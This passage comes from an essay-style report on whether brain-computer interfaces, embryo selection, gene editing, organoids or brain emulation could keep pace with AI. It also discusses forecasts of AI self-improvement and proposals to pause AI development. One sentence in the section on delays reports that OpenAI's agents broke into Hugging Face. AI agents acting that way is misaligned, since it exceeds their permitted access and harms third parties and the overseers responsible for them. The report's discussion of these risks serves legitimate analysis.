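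The gains from better decoding are also limited, because a decoder that already gets nine words in ten right can improve by only one more word in ten. That improvement matters a great deal to a paralysed person, who would otherwise have to correct the tenth word, but it doesn't help her think of a better sentence.

### Faster neuroscience

A more ambitious reply is that AI could solve the neuroscience. Amodei, who heads Anthropic and wrote with Marblestone about the limits of neural recording, argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He meant AI that outperforms Nobel prizewinners in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He expected this faster progress to include better tools for measuring and changing neural activity.

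If he is right and neuroscience moves ten times faster, the doubling time for recorded neurons would fall from 7.4 years to about nine months, which is still twice the present doubling time of AI's horizon. Amodei himself lists reasons why intelligence alone can't speed up everything, including that cells and animals take time to grow and that trials involve people. Testing a change to an implant also requires surgery, whereas an AI system can test a change to a program in minutes.

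The same help also speeds up AI. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. Both numbers are uncertain. The true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to take METR's judgement on trust. I know of no comparable measurement for implant research, nor of any report of anything like a doubling there.

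For the advocates, the deeper problem with Amodei's scenario is that powerful AI comes first and then speeds up neuroscience. People might then get excellent implants within a decade, and could follow Musk's idea of merging late and going along for the ride. But something else would have to keep the AI safe during that decade.

### Smarter engineers, better implants

Some enthusiasts think implants could start a feedback loop. If everyone at Neuralink had a device that made them cleverer, they would design a better one, which would make them cleverer again. The familiar argument for runaway AI is the same, except that it is about programs instead of engineers.

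The loop would probably be slow. Suppose each generation of implant takes unaided engineers four years to design and another four to test, and that each new implant makes its owners 20 per cent faster at design. The first design takes four years, and the next four take 3.3, 2.8, 2.3 and 1.9, but testing takes four years every time. Five generations would therefore take about 34 years, 20 of them spent on tests, and would leave the engineers 2.5 times as fast at design as when they started. Skipping the tests would cut the total to about 14 years, but few engineers would agree to have five untested implants put in their brains.

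Larger gains per generation would shorten this, and a really large one could change the conclusion. But the loop can't begin until an implant makes a healthy person better at engineering, and none has. A similar loop in AI seems to have begun, if METR's estimate for Anthropic is roughly right. In his commentary on that study, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks AI may be less than a year from improving itself without people. He bases this on what he calls a naive extrapolation, and he allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

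### Selling interfaces to the public

Trent McConaghy, an AI entrepreneur, hopes the market will speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces. He calls his programme bci/acc, or BCI accelerationism, after a movement of technological optimists who want faster progress. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, he says superintelligence is perhaps three to ten years away and that people will be to it as ants are to people. He doesn't expect a slowdown to work, because one country or company that ignored it could dominate the rest. He wants people to become able to compete with superintelligence instead.

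McConaghy's slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, start with products people might buy without surgery. Glasses with subtitles and eye-tracking would let friends send each other silent messages. A camera in the frame would record everything the wearer sees, creating a "perfect memory" to search or share. Once people were used to this, they would want more speed and would envy patients whose implants gave them an advantage. Some would accept optogenetics, which makes neurons respond to light through an added gene, and others would accept electrodes. The machine part, with at least 100 times the brain's storage and computing power, would grow until it did most of the thinking, and eventually the biological part would disappear.

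He is right that demand can change what people accept. Healthy people already pay surgeons to reshape their noses or correct their eyesight. As he suggests, if large Western countries refused to allow implants, a smaller one might allow them in order to get ahead.

But the products at the start of his sequence may remove the reason for the later ones. If glasses can already send messages and search a recording of the wearer's day, she gains little from an implant that does the same. There is also little to envy so far, since nobody has shown that an implant gives a healthy person a clear advantage over an ordinary computer mouse. His dates are the bigger problem. If the number of neurons that can be recorded doubles every 7.4 years, it would grow by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.6 in three to ten years. Demand is also growing for AI, which people can use without an implant.

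McConaghy also concedes the share premise in his last stage. He says the result is "all still you" at every stage, but this claim depends on the arguments about gradual change that Chalmers and Schneider dispute.

### Already merged with a chatbot

Perhaps no device is needed. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the skull. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers say the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it with him, can easily consult it, and automatically trusts its contents. Clark applied this view to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). McConaghy's slides borrow Clark's description of people as "natural-born cyborgs".

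This reply has become much stronger since language models appeared. Earlier computers made people learn commands and menus, and one hope for brain interfaces was that they would remove that need. A language model works in the language its user already thinks and argues in. Much of what people hoped to get from a faster link is therefore already available on ordinary phones, before superintelligence has arrived. On Clark's view, the timing premise is false because the merger has already happened.

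But Otto trusts his notebook because he wrote it, whereas a chatbot's answers come from a system that a company trained, so a sensible user checks the important ones. The more she checks, the less the chatbot resembles part of her memory. If she stops checking, the chatbot passes Clark and Chalmers's test more easily, but she has less control over what she believes.

The notebook also does nothing without Otto, while the model behind the chatbot can be used by a million other people, or by a firm that employs nobody. Even if the model counts as part of her mind, an employer can still buy it without hiring her. So Clark may well be right about what a mind is, but that wouldn't change the share and competition premises. In the terms used here, she and her chatbot are a hybrid, and she keeps pace only as long as she adds something or decides what the chatbot does.

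### If it happens in 2028, or in 2050

How much lateness matters depends on when AI overtakes people, and forecasters disagree by decades. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects AI to automate coding around 2027 to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in spring 2026, and their median date for AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Part of the difference is in the definitions, since automated coding covers one occupation, while the institute's AGI has to beat a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute suspects that its median expert underestimates progress.

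The electrode trends give a rough idea of what each date would allow. These are the factors by which the number of recorded neurons would grow from the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4 years | 1.5 | 9 |
| 3.6 years | 2.2 | 100 |
| 2 years | 4 | 4,100 |

Neuralink's implant has about 1,000 electrodes. If its successors followed these trends, they would have at most 4,000 by the end of 2030, and any implant patients could buy by then would have to be in trials already. Implants would come too late to affect who writes software. A laboratory breakthrough next year would barely change this, because the trials alone would take up most of the remaining time.

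By 2050 an implant might have anywhere from 9,000 to 4 million electrodes, though the higher figure assumes that light-based methods work in people. Developers would have time to build several generations of devices and test them in healthy volunteers. A child born today could grow up with an implant, and Vinge suggested that connections might work best if they formed while the brain was developing. The advocates' programme therefore makes most sense if AI progress is slow.

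People who connected their brains to machines in 2050 would be connecting them to AI that had improved for another 24 years and would keep improving. To understand more, and not just control a computer faster, they would need not only electrodes but devices that can write knowledge into a brain. Nobody has done that yet, so there is no doubling time to extrapolate.

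## Genetic enhancement, brain emulation and proposals to delay AI

Some ways of raising human intelligence do not require connecting a brain to a computer. Parents can choose among embryos, and biologists may one day edit genes or grow extra brain tissue. Whole brain emulation would replace the living brain with a computer simulation. Like implants, all of these methods would have to develop quickly enough to keep pace with AI. Changes made to an embryo face a further delay of about twenty years while the child grows up.

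### What choosing an embryo can gain

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, and the parents and their doctor pick one to implant. A company can read each embryo's DNA and add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants that go with higher test scores. The total is called a polygenic score. If the parents implant the embryo with the highest score instead of picking one at random,

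expected gain = expected maximum of *n* normal draws × spread among siblings × predictor accuracy

The first factor is how far the best of *n* embryos stands above the average one, in standard deviations. For ten embryos it is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but siblings resemble each other. If their IQs correlate at 0.5, the spread within a family is 15 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 10.6 points. Accuracy means the correlation between score and IQ among siblings. With a correlation of 0.3, the gain is

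1.54 × 10.6 × 0.3 ≈ 4.9 points

The table shows how the gain changes with the number of embryos and the accuracy of the score.

| Correlation within families | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.44 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 11.7 | 15.1 |
| 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

The bottom row matches the assumptions in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, where Shulman and Bostrom (2014) simulated what parents could gain from a very good predictor. No such predictor existed, and they saw weak prediction as the main technical barrier, but they still expected selection on its own to have significant, though probably not drastic, effects over the next 50 years. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a later cost-benefit analysis, put the maximum gain from choosing among ten embryos using scores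 based on common variants at 9 IQ points.

In September 2026 the American startup Nucleus Genomics announced a model that could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos. Parents who skipped the test would get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the company's figure implies a gain of about 7 points. A study published in 2019 had estimated gains of about 3 points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. Nucleus says its score explains about 19 per cent of the differences in ability between siblings, a correlation of 0.44 (√0.19). The third row of the table shows that this correlation would give 7 points, so the claim depends on whether the score is really that accurate.

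### How far to trust the scores

Nucleus reached the 19 per cent figure by testing its score against a reasoning test from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and then adjusting for the test's unreliability. Some adjustment is reasonable, because parents care about a child's lasting ability rather than her luck on one test day, but it makes a large difference. If the test had a reliability of 0.6, the uncorrected share would be about 11 per cent and the gain about 5.5 points.

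That is close to the 6 points that *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives as the maximum gain from ten embryos. The post also notes that a person's scores on two IQ tests taken 30 days apart differ by 8 points on average. The 6-point ceiling comes from estimates of how much of the IQ differences among siblings common variants could ever explain. Those estimates probably didn't correct for unreliable tests, so the gap between the post's figures and the company's may be smaller than it seems.

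Another criticism is that genetic scores partly measure upbringing. People with similar DNA tend to live in similar places and have similar incomes, so a score can pick up the effects of money or schools. UC Davis Letters & Science Magazine reports that a score for years of education explains about 15 per cent of the differences in schooling among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings, who share a home. Nucleus tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which answers much of this objection, but only for people of European ancestry, for whom scores predict better than they do for everyone else.

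The same post describes a stranger result from the UK Biobank. Variants that seemed to raise IQ in the people who carried them tended to go with lower IQ in children whose parents carried them, with a correlation of −0.588. The post treats this as a sign that the data contain distortions nobody understands yet, and doesn't conclude that genes work in opposite directions in parents and children.

A week before Nucleus announced its model, an American advertising watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. At a correlation of 0.44, the child from the top-scoring embryo would have a higher IQ than a sibling from another embryo in the batch only about seven times in ten. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics shouldn't use such screening yet. *PEStimate*, a 2026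 paper on screening for disease, lists among the reasons for such objections low accuracy, the small number of embryos, and the impossibility of checking the predictions by experiment, because the children are too young. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) points out that scientists disagree about what the scores can do.

A gain of 5 IQ points would hardly be noticeable in one child, but it matters more at the extremes of a population. Among 100,000 babies born each year with IQs normally distributed around 100, about 135 would have an IQ above 145. If all of them came from selected embryos and the average rose by 5 points, about 380 would. The world would gain roughly 250 exceptionally able people a year, starting in the late 2040s. This would still not meet Yudkowsky's requirement of a mind beyond the cleverest living person.

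### Repeated selection and gene editing

To get much larger effects, biologists would have to select embryos over several generations without waiting for each one to grow up. In iterated embryo selection, they would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these with cells from other selected embryos, and choose again. A generation would take months instead of decades. *New Paper* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that iterated embryo selection might be the only form of enhancement, apart from whole brain emulation, powerful enough to affect how AI turns out.

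Five rounds at 4.9 points each would add about 25 points if the gain per round stayed constant. The real gain would probably be smaller, because each round uses up some of the useful genetic variation and the score becomes less reliable as the embryos' genomes diverge from those of the people whose data were used to build it.

Lab-grown eggs would also help with a single round of selection, because they would remove the limit on the number of embryos. Herasight, a competitor of Nucleus, treats this as a priority, according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. But the returns diminish quickly. In the table, going from 10 embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain. Researchers have bred healthy mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but they have not done this in people. The first children would need years of follow-up before any careful doctor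 offered the method widely.

Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA instead of selecting among embryos whose DNA varies by chance. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He had targeted a single gene, the edits did not come out as planned, and a court sent him to prison. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants. If a typical helpful variant added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 successful edits in the same embryo. Biologists would also need to know which variants affect intelligence, whereas a polygenic score can predict well using nearby variants that have no effect themselves. Herasight's spokesman told SynBioBeta that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away".

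Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for edited children to grow up. Doctors already treat sickle-cell disease by taking out blood-forming cells, editing them and putting them back. Brains can't be treated this way, so the editing tool would have to reach billions of neurons inside the skull without damaging them. Many of the genes that influence intelligence probably act while the brain is forming, so changing them at age 30 might achieve little. Nobody has raised a person's intelligence by editing genes at any age.

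### Drugs and lab-grown brain tissue

Drugs are the only route that requires no wait, since people already take them. Students and programmers use drugs such as methylphenidate, a stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, and modafinil, which is prescribed for sleepiness. In healthy people who aren't short of sleep, the measured benefits are small. Even a gain of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a generous estimate, would equal 3 IQ points and wear off within hours.

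Stimulants can make people work harder without making them think better. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave healthy volunteers stimulants or a placebo and asked them to pack a virtual rucksack with the most valuable items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked harder and tried more combinations, but they chose their moves less well and were no more likely to find the best solution. A drug that made people much more intelligent would be the ideal form of enhancement, because it could reach millions of adults in a year, but there is no candidate for one.

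Brain organoids are small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, proposes adding them to the human brain so that people can keep up with AI, and compares them with BCIs in a mathematical model. In the model, a person's capacity is the brain's own plus whatever the BCI or organoid adds, while AI's capacity grows exponentially.

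The model assumes that a person truly consents to a decision only if her own brain does the processing that settles it. A BCI can add any amount of computing power, but everything she consents to must still pass through her natural brain, whose limits mean that AI eventually gets ahead. Organoid tissue counts as part of her brain and raises those limits, but the larger the organoid, the greater the risk that she will no longer be the same person. Kitamura therefore prefers combining an organoid with a BCI, because the organoid can be smaller if a machine supplies the rest of the computing power.

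The point about consent is a good one and fits the shipping owner's trouble approving a million decisions a day. But the optimistic conclusion assumes that organoids can grow without limit. If AI matched the brain today and doubled its capacity every year, keeping up with organoids alone would take one extra brain's worth of tissue after a year and 1,023 after ten, about 1.4 tonnes. Kitamura also leaves out how fast the technology would develop, and says that future work should include it. In 2022 researchers at Stanford transplanted human organoids into newborn rats, and the tissue connected to the rats' brains and responded to touch on their whiskers. There is no evidence yet that organoids can improve thinking in people.

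### Copying a brain into software

Whole brain emulation could start with an already educated adult. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation, which has to reproduce the internal steps behind the brain's outputs, from simulation, which only has to reproduce the outputs. In the report's example, a language model trained on a woman's diary could copy her style, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down. An emulation would have the memory, or could report that it had none.

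To build a brain emulation, researchers would record a living brain's activity. After the subject died, they would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices, and trace every neuron and connection. They would then fit a computer model to these data. Progress depends heavily on the size of the animal.

| Brain | Map of its connections | Recordings and models |
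|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, about 300 neurons | about ten complete maps | half the neurons recorded; models reproduce simple behaviour |
| Adult fruit fly, about 140,000 | complete | models of the whole brain predict responses in feeding and grooming |
| Zebrafish larva, about 100,000 | imaged, tracing unfinished | about 80 per cent of the brain recorded |
| Mouse, about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent | about a million neurons recorded at once |
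| Human, about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, about a millionth | rough simulations approaching full scale |

The human entry in the last column refers to supercomputer runs that tested the hardware. They simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but the neurons were greatly simplified and their wiring wasn't copied from a real person. The fly's brain is the largest for which researchers have both a full map and a working model, and that model is still far from an emulation.

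Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm and about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish work. At $100 a neuron, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, though new compression methods can shrink such data up to 128-fold. Both figures should keep falling, since AI now does much of the tracing people used to do by hand.

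Recording a brain's activity is harder than mapping its structure, because a microscope can scan a preserved brain over several years, while activity has to be recorded in a living one. No method has yet captured more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They hope to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then to infer the behaviour of human neurons from maps alone. Nobody knows yet which details such a map must include. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

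*A Path to Human Autonomy*, a long forum essay, predicts a complete scan of a human brain by the mid-2030s and a running emulation perhaps two years later. The human sample published in 2024 was a cubic millimetre, and a whole brain is about 20 doublings larger. To reach that size by 2035, the mapped volume would have to double about every six and a half months. This isn't impossible if AI does most of the work, but it is much faster than anything the field has achieved with mammals.

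A working brain emulation would be a program with a large data file, so its owners could copy it, pause it, restore it from a backup, or run it faster on better hardware. They could turn one excellent emulated engineer into a thousand as fast as they could copy the file, and none of the copies would need training. People would disagree about whether the original engineer had survived, but the emulations would still be able to do the work.

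AI already has these advantages, though, and would probably cost less than emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. For 86 billion neurons that comes to 1.3 to 2.6 million gigabytes, the combined memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the latest AI chips. That is affordable for a large data centre, but it would emulate only one person, and a language model needs far fewer chips. An emulation also has to reproduce everything the brain does, including keeping a body breathing and balanced. Engineers can redesign an AI system when they find a better method, but they couldn't easily redesign a copied brain because they would have copied it without understanding it.

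### Cleverer people for a harder problem

None of this makes a good case for racing against AI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, but they still write in If Anyone Builds It that "humanity should be augmenting humans". They want smarter people to work on alignment, and they insist that augmentation is no substitute for halting AI research.

The argument for halting AI while enhancing people is more coherent than the plan to race it. If people can't recover from losing control of a superintelligence even once, alignment researchers can't learn by trial and error. They need to notice that a plan will fail before anyone tries it, which takes judgement more than speed. With a halt in force, there would be no superintelligence to outthink, so enhanced people would only need to think better than the researchers who are stuck today.

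Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is less willing to rely on a halt. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he argued that someone would eventually build a superintelligence unless a world government monitored every small group with a few processors, and that people using ordinary tools by hand could never compete with it. He therefore wanted people and machines to cooperate much more closely, so that people would keep making the decisions instead of becoming pets. BCIs could cut the delay in each exchange from seconds to milliseconds, and uploading might follow later.

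By January 2025, Vitalik Buterin had also suggested a way to gain time, which was to build large AI chips that would stop working unless international bodies renewed their permission every week. Governments could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. The brain-computer interfaces he hopes for would take much longer than that to develop, so the pause would end before they were ready.

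Some forum writers hope to avoid alignment altogether. The post *Biological superintelligence* argues that a mind built like a human brain would not need to be aligned if it arrived before AGI. The proposal covers emulations, implants and genetically engineered "superbrains", perhaps in larger skulls, as well as software that copies only the brain's general design. The software is the weakest part, because it would be a new kind of AI without a human's life experience, and nobody would know whether it shared human values. Even a real person with vastly greater abilities could turn out badly, as Vinge feared.

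A commenter on the post replied that uploads, implants and altered embryos would all probably come too late, and that changing adults would be "tougher and more limited". The post expresses hope that AI below human level could speed up the biology. Such AI could certainly help with reading genomes and tracing neurons, but children would still take just as long to grow up.

*A Path to Human Autonomy* rejects merging with AI as a compromise and proposes that people become digital while keeping their values. It argues that emulations and other digital people would have a head start in improving themselves, so a rogue AI would have to catch up with them. The essay acknowledges that governments would have to hold AI back until that head start exists. Its preferred method is nationalising the leading laboratories, which by its estimate might gain two years, "maybe even three".

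### Weeks of delay and decades of waiting

The delay a route needs is the time between when AI would otherwise overtake people and when the route could deliver. A child born in 2027 from an embryo selected today could finish a doctorate at 24 and start work on alignment in 2051. If AI would otherwise overtake alignment researchers in 2030, the world would have to delay it by 21 years.

| Route | Gain shown in people | Possible date of useful work | Delay needed if AI overtakes people in 2030 |
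|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | very small, lasts hours | now | none |
| Embryo selection | predicted only | about 2051 | 21 years |
| Repeated selection or embryo editing, if ready by 2036 | none | about 2061 | 31 years |
| Editing adults, if ready by 2040 | none | 2040 | 10 years |
| Emulation, on the forum essay's forecast | none | about 2037 | 7 years |

The dates for repeated selection and for editing are guesses that allow ten years or more for research and trials. They could easily be too early.

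The delays that AI companies accepted in 2026 were far shorter than the time a genetically enhanced child would need to grow up. In August, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, this time until it was confident that it had better safeguards. Both companies paused to repair their security, not to give human enhancement time to catch up.

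Calls for a longer slowdown also ask for far less time than genetic enhancement or brain emulation would need. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of gaining "an extra year or two". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, companies coordinate the pace of progress, and governments cooperate worldwide. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Two weeks later Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

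A delay of a year or two could still be very valuable because it would give every existing alignment researcher more time without requiring any new biology. It would help enhancement only if a treatment is already close to ready or if AI turns out to develop slowly. If human-level AI is forecast for around 2050, a one-year delay would give the child born in 2027 enough time.

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a worldwide halt to AI development lasting decades, which they call for. *A Path to Human Autonomy* doubts that anyone could enforce one, since researchers can look for better algorithms on ordinary computers. It also argues that banning large training runs might backfire, because researchers would turn to that search and the first large run after the ban would produce a huge leap in capability. This probably overstates the danger, as testing new algorithms also takes a great deal of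 computing power, but a twenty-year halt would still give people a long time to find ways around it.

### Who else would get smarter

Enhanced people might also choose to build AI. MIRI raised this possibility in 2013 and couldn't decide whether enhancement would help or harm. It worried that adding able researchers might speed up AI capabilities more than safety, because capabilities work is easier to do in parallel, while safety work depends more on one insight leading to the next. If ten people work on capabilities for every one on safety, and newly enhanced people divide the same way, each extra safety researcher comes with ten extra capabilities researchers.

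MIRI also gave the main reply, that a more intelligent humanity might be wiser and so more likely to get AI right. This is possible, but many of the cleverest people alive already work on AI capabilities, some while warning about the danger. A halt is a better answer because it would stop the dangerous work for as long as it lasted. Enhancement without a halt is therefore worse than late, since it could make dangerous AI arrive sooner.

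Yudkowsky and Soares worry that brain research could help AI developers first, and this concern applies most strongly to emulation. A detailed map of the cortex might suggest a better design for AI years before researchers could emulate a whole brain, and a company would have a strong incentive to use it. Zanichelli and colleagues report a more hopeful view, that AI with a brain-like design might be easier to align. Recent AI has owed little to neuroscience, so brain research may not help developers much. Embryo selection carries little of this risk, because an engineer could learn almost nothing about how the brain thinks from a list of genetic variants that predict test results.

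The last worry is fairness. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* compares the new companies to the film *Gattaca*, in which society splits into genetic haves and have-nots. The first buyers will be people who can afford IVF and the test, and the scores work best for those of European descent. Ishii's *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* (2026) also warns that parents may treat a child as a product that failed to meet its specification. It suggests that governments consider prohibiting the practice, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases.

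Embryo selection currently has too small an effect to create a genetic caste. A gain of 5 IQ points is half the usual difference between siblings. Repeated selection could create a caste if it raised IQ by 25 points or more, but supporters answer that governments could pay for it, as some already do for IVF. Public approval might also grow. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys in which 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence, and notes that IVF was about as unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

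For alignment, though, equal access isn't necessary. A few hundred exceptional researchers might be enough, and *A Path to Human Autonomy* requires only a "brave and trustworthy few" who volunteer for radical changes. But somebody would have to decide who is trustworthy, and the people they chose would then be more capable than anyone who might want to remove them.
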